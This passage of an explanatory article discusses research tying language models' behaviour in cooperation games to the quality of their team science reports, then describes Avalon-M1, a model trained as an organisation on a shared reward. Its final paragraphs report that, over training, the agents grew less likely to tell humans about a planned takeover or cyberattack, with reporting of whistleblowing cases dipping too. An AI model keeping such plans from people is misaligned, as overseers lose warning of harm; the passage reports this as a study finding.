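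Three of the games were versions of the public goods, common-pool resource and collective-risk games, and a fourth let players punish those who took too much from the common pool. In the weakest-link game, every player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in either group, minus its own effort. If all players choose 10, everyone gets 10, but if one chooses 0, the others get nothing for their effort. The O-ring game, named after an economic model in which one faulty part can ruin a product, multiplies together the contributions of a group's members.

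The same models then analysed data and wrote scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents shared one budget and worked in sequence on tasks such as finding faults in sensor readings. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. Reports scored higher on quality if they had features such as specific numbers, statistical tests and references to other teams' work. In all, the researchers ran 17,388 simulations.

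The next table shows the average change in a report's score when a model's value in a game was one standard deviation higher and all other measured factors stayed the same.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More contributed, collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More taken from the pool, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
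| More taken, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken, common pool with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More contributed to the group, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

All these associations except +0.043 are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they don't consistently show that more cooperative models make better teams. Models that put in more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but these were less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

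Only O-ring behaviour had effects in the same direction that were also large for two of the outcomes. Even this result is hard to interpret, because players need to take from the pool to do their part. Each of ten players takes up to 10 units from a pool of 200, and the quality of its work is the amount it took divided by 10. A group's output is

1000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of its five members' quality)

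Each player earns 20 minus what it took, but only if both groups reach an output of 50. If everyone takes 5, output is 1000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 23, so the groups fail and each player loses 5. If everyone takes 6, output is 1000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54, and each player earns 14. If everyone takes 10, the groups succeed but each player earns only 10. Taking more is therefore cooperative up to 6 and wasteful above it, so the average amount a model takes doesn't by itself measure greed.

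The opposite effects of taking from the two common pools are also suspicious, because the games are nearly identical and a language model that takes a lot in one probably does so in the other. When two measures are correlated, a statistical model has trouble separating their effects and may give one a large positive value and the other a large negative one. For a language model one standard deviation higher on both measures, the effects on quality largely cancel, leaving 0.651 − 0.520 = +0.131.

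The researchers tried to rule out general ability as the explanation by controlling for model size, whether the model had extended reasoning, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They also controlled for the task, budget and team size. These controls make it less likely that the games merely identify capable models, but the models could still differ in unmeasured ways, such as how well their developers trained them to use tools.

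The small number of models limits the evidence more than the number of simulations does. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model has only one value per game, so only 41 models are available for estimating the effects of six games and five measures of ability. Many of these models also come from the same families. The researchers' prediction equation has no term for other differences between models, so it treats results from the same model as more independent than they are. The true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

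A correlation across models could help a company choose which models to test further, if it also held for models left out of the analysis. It can't show that making a model more cooperative in these games would improve its teamwork, and the researchers describe their result as predictive rather than causal. When they prompted agents to consider what others were thinking, the agents cooperated more in the games, but their reports improved only in completeness.

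One run of all six games takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a scientific report, but a reliable profile needs about 20 runs, which take about as long as three reports. A company can reuse the profile, however.

### Training a model on the group's reward

Most of these models learned to work alone or with a human user before researchers put them into teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model as an organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists with different roles. They share files and a message board, and every agent gets the same credit for the group's result during training.

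This risks the same credit assignment problem as in StarCraft, but the training still improved the organisations' results. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organisation with eight hires and 23.8% as a single agent. Across 16 tests, organisations gained 3.6 percentage points on average, though they didn't help with coding.

Much of that gain came from doing more work, since a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of it. The organisation's main advantage was speed, because its members worked in parallel and reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

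Two other models scored lower as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 tests, which agrees with the losses Sun and colleagues found in pairs. Training on the group's reward may have taught Avalon-M1 to avoid such losses. For instance, the share of its runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But Avalon-M1 had also practised with the message board and the other tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate cooperation.

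A shared reward didn't make Avalon-M1 consistently more cooperative outside its usual work. In collective-action experiments, Zarov and colleagues found that cooperation didn't improve uniformly over training and depended on the incentives and on how rules were enforced. The researchers work for General Reasoning, which built the model, so these are a developer's findings about its own product. The company has published its training method, which makes the findings easier for others to check.

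Cooperation within a group can also harm outsiders, so Zarov and colleagues tested whether their agents would take part in harmful schemes. None took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at every stage of training, at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report.

As training progressed, however, the agents became less likely to tell humans about a planned takeover or cyberattack. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.
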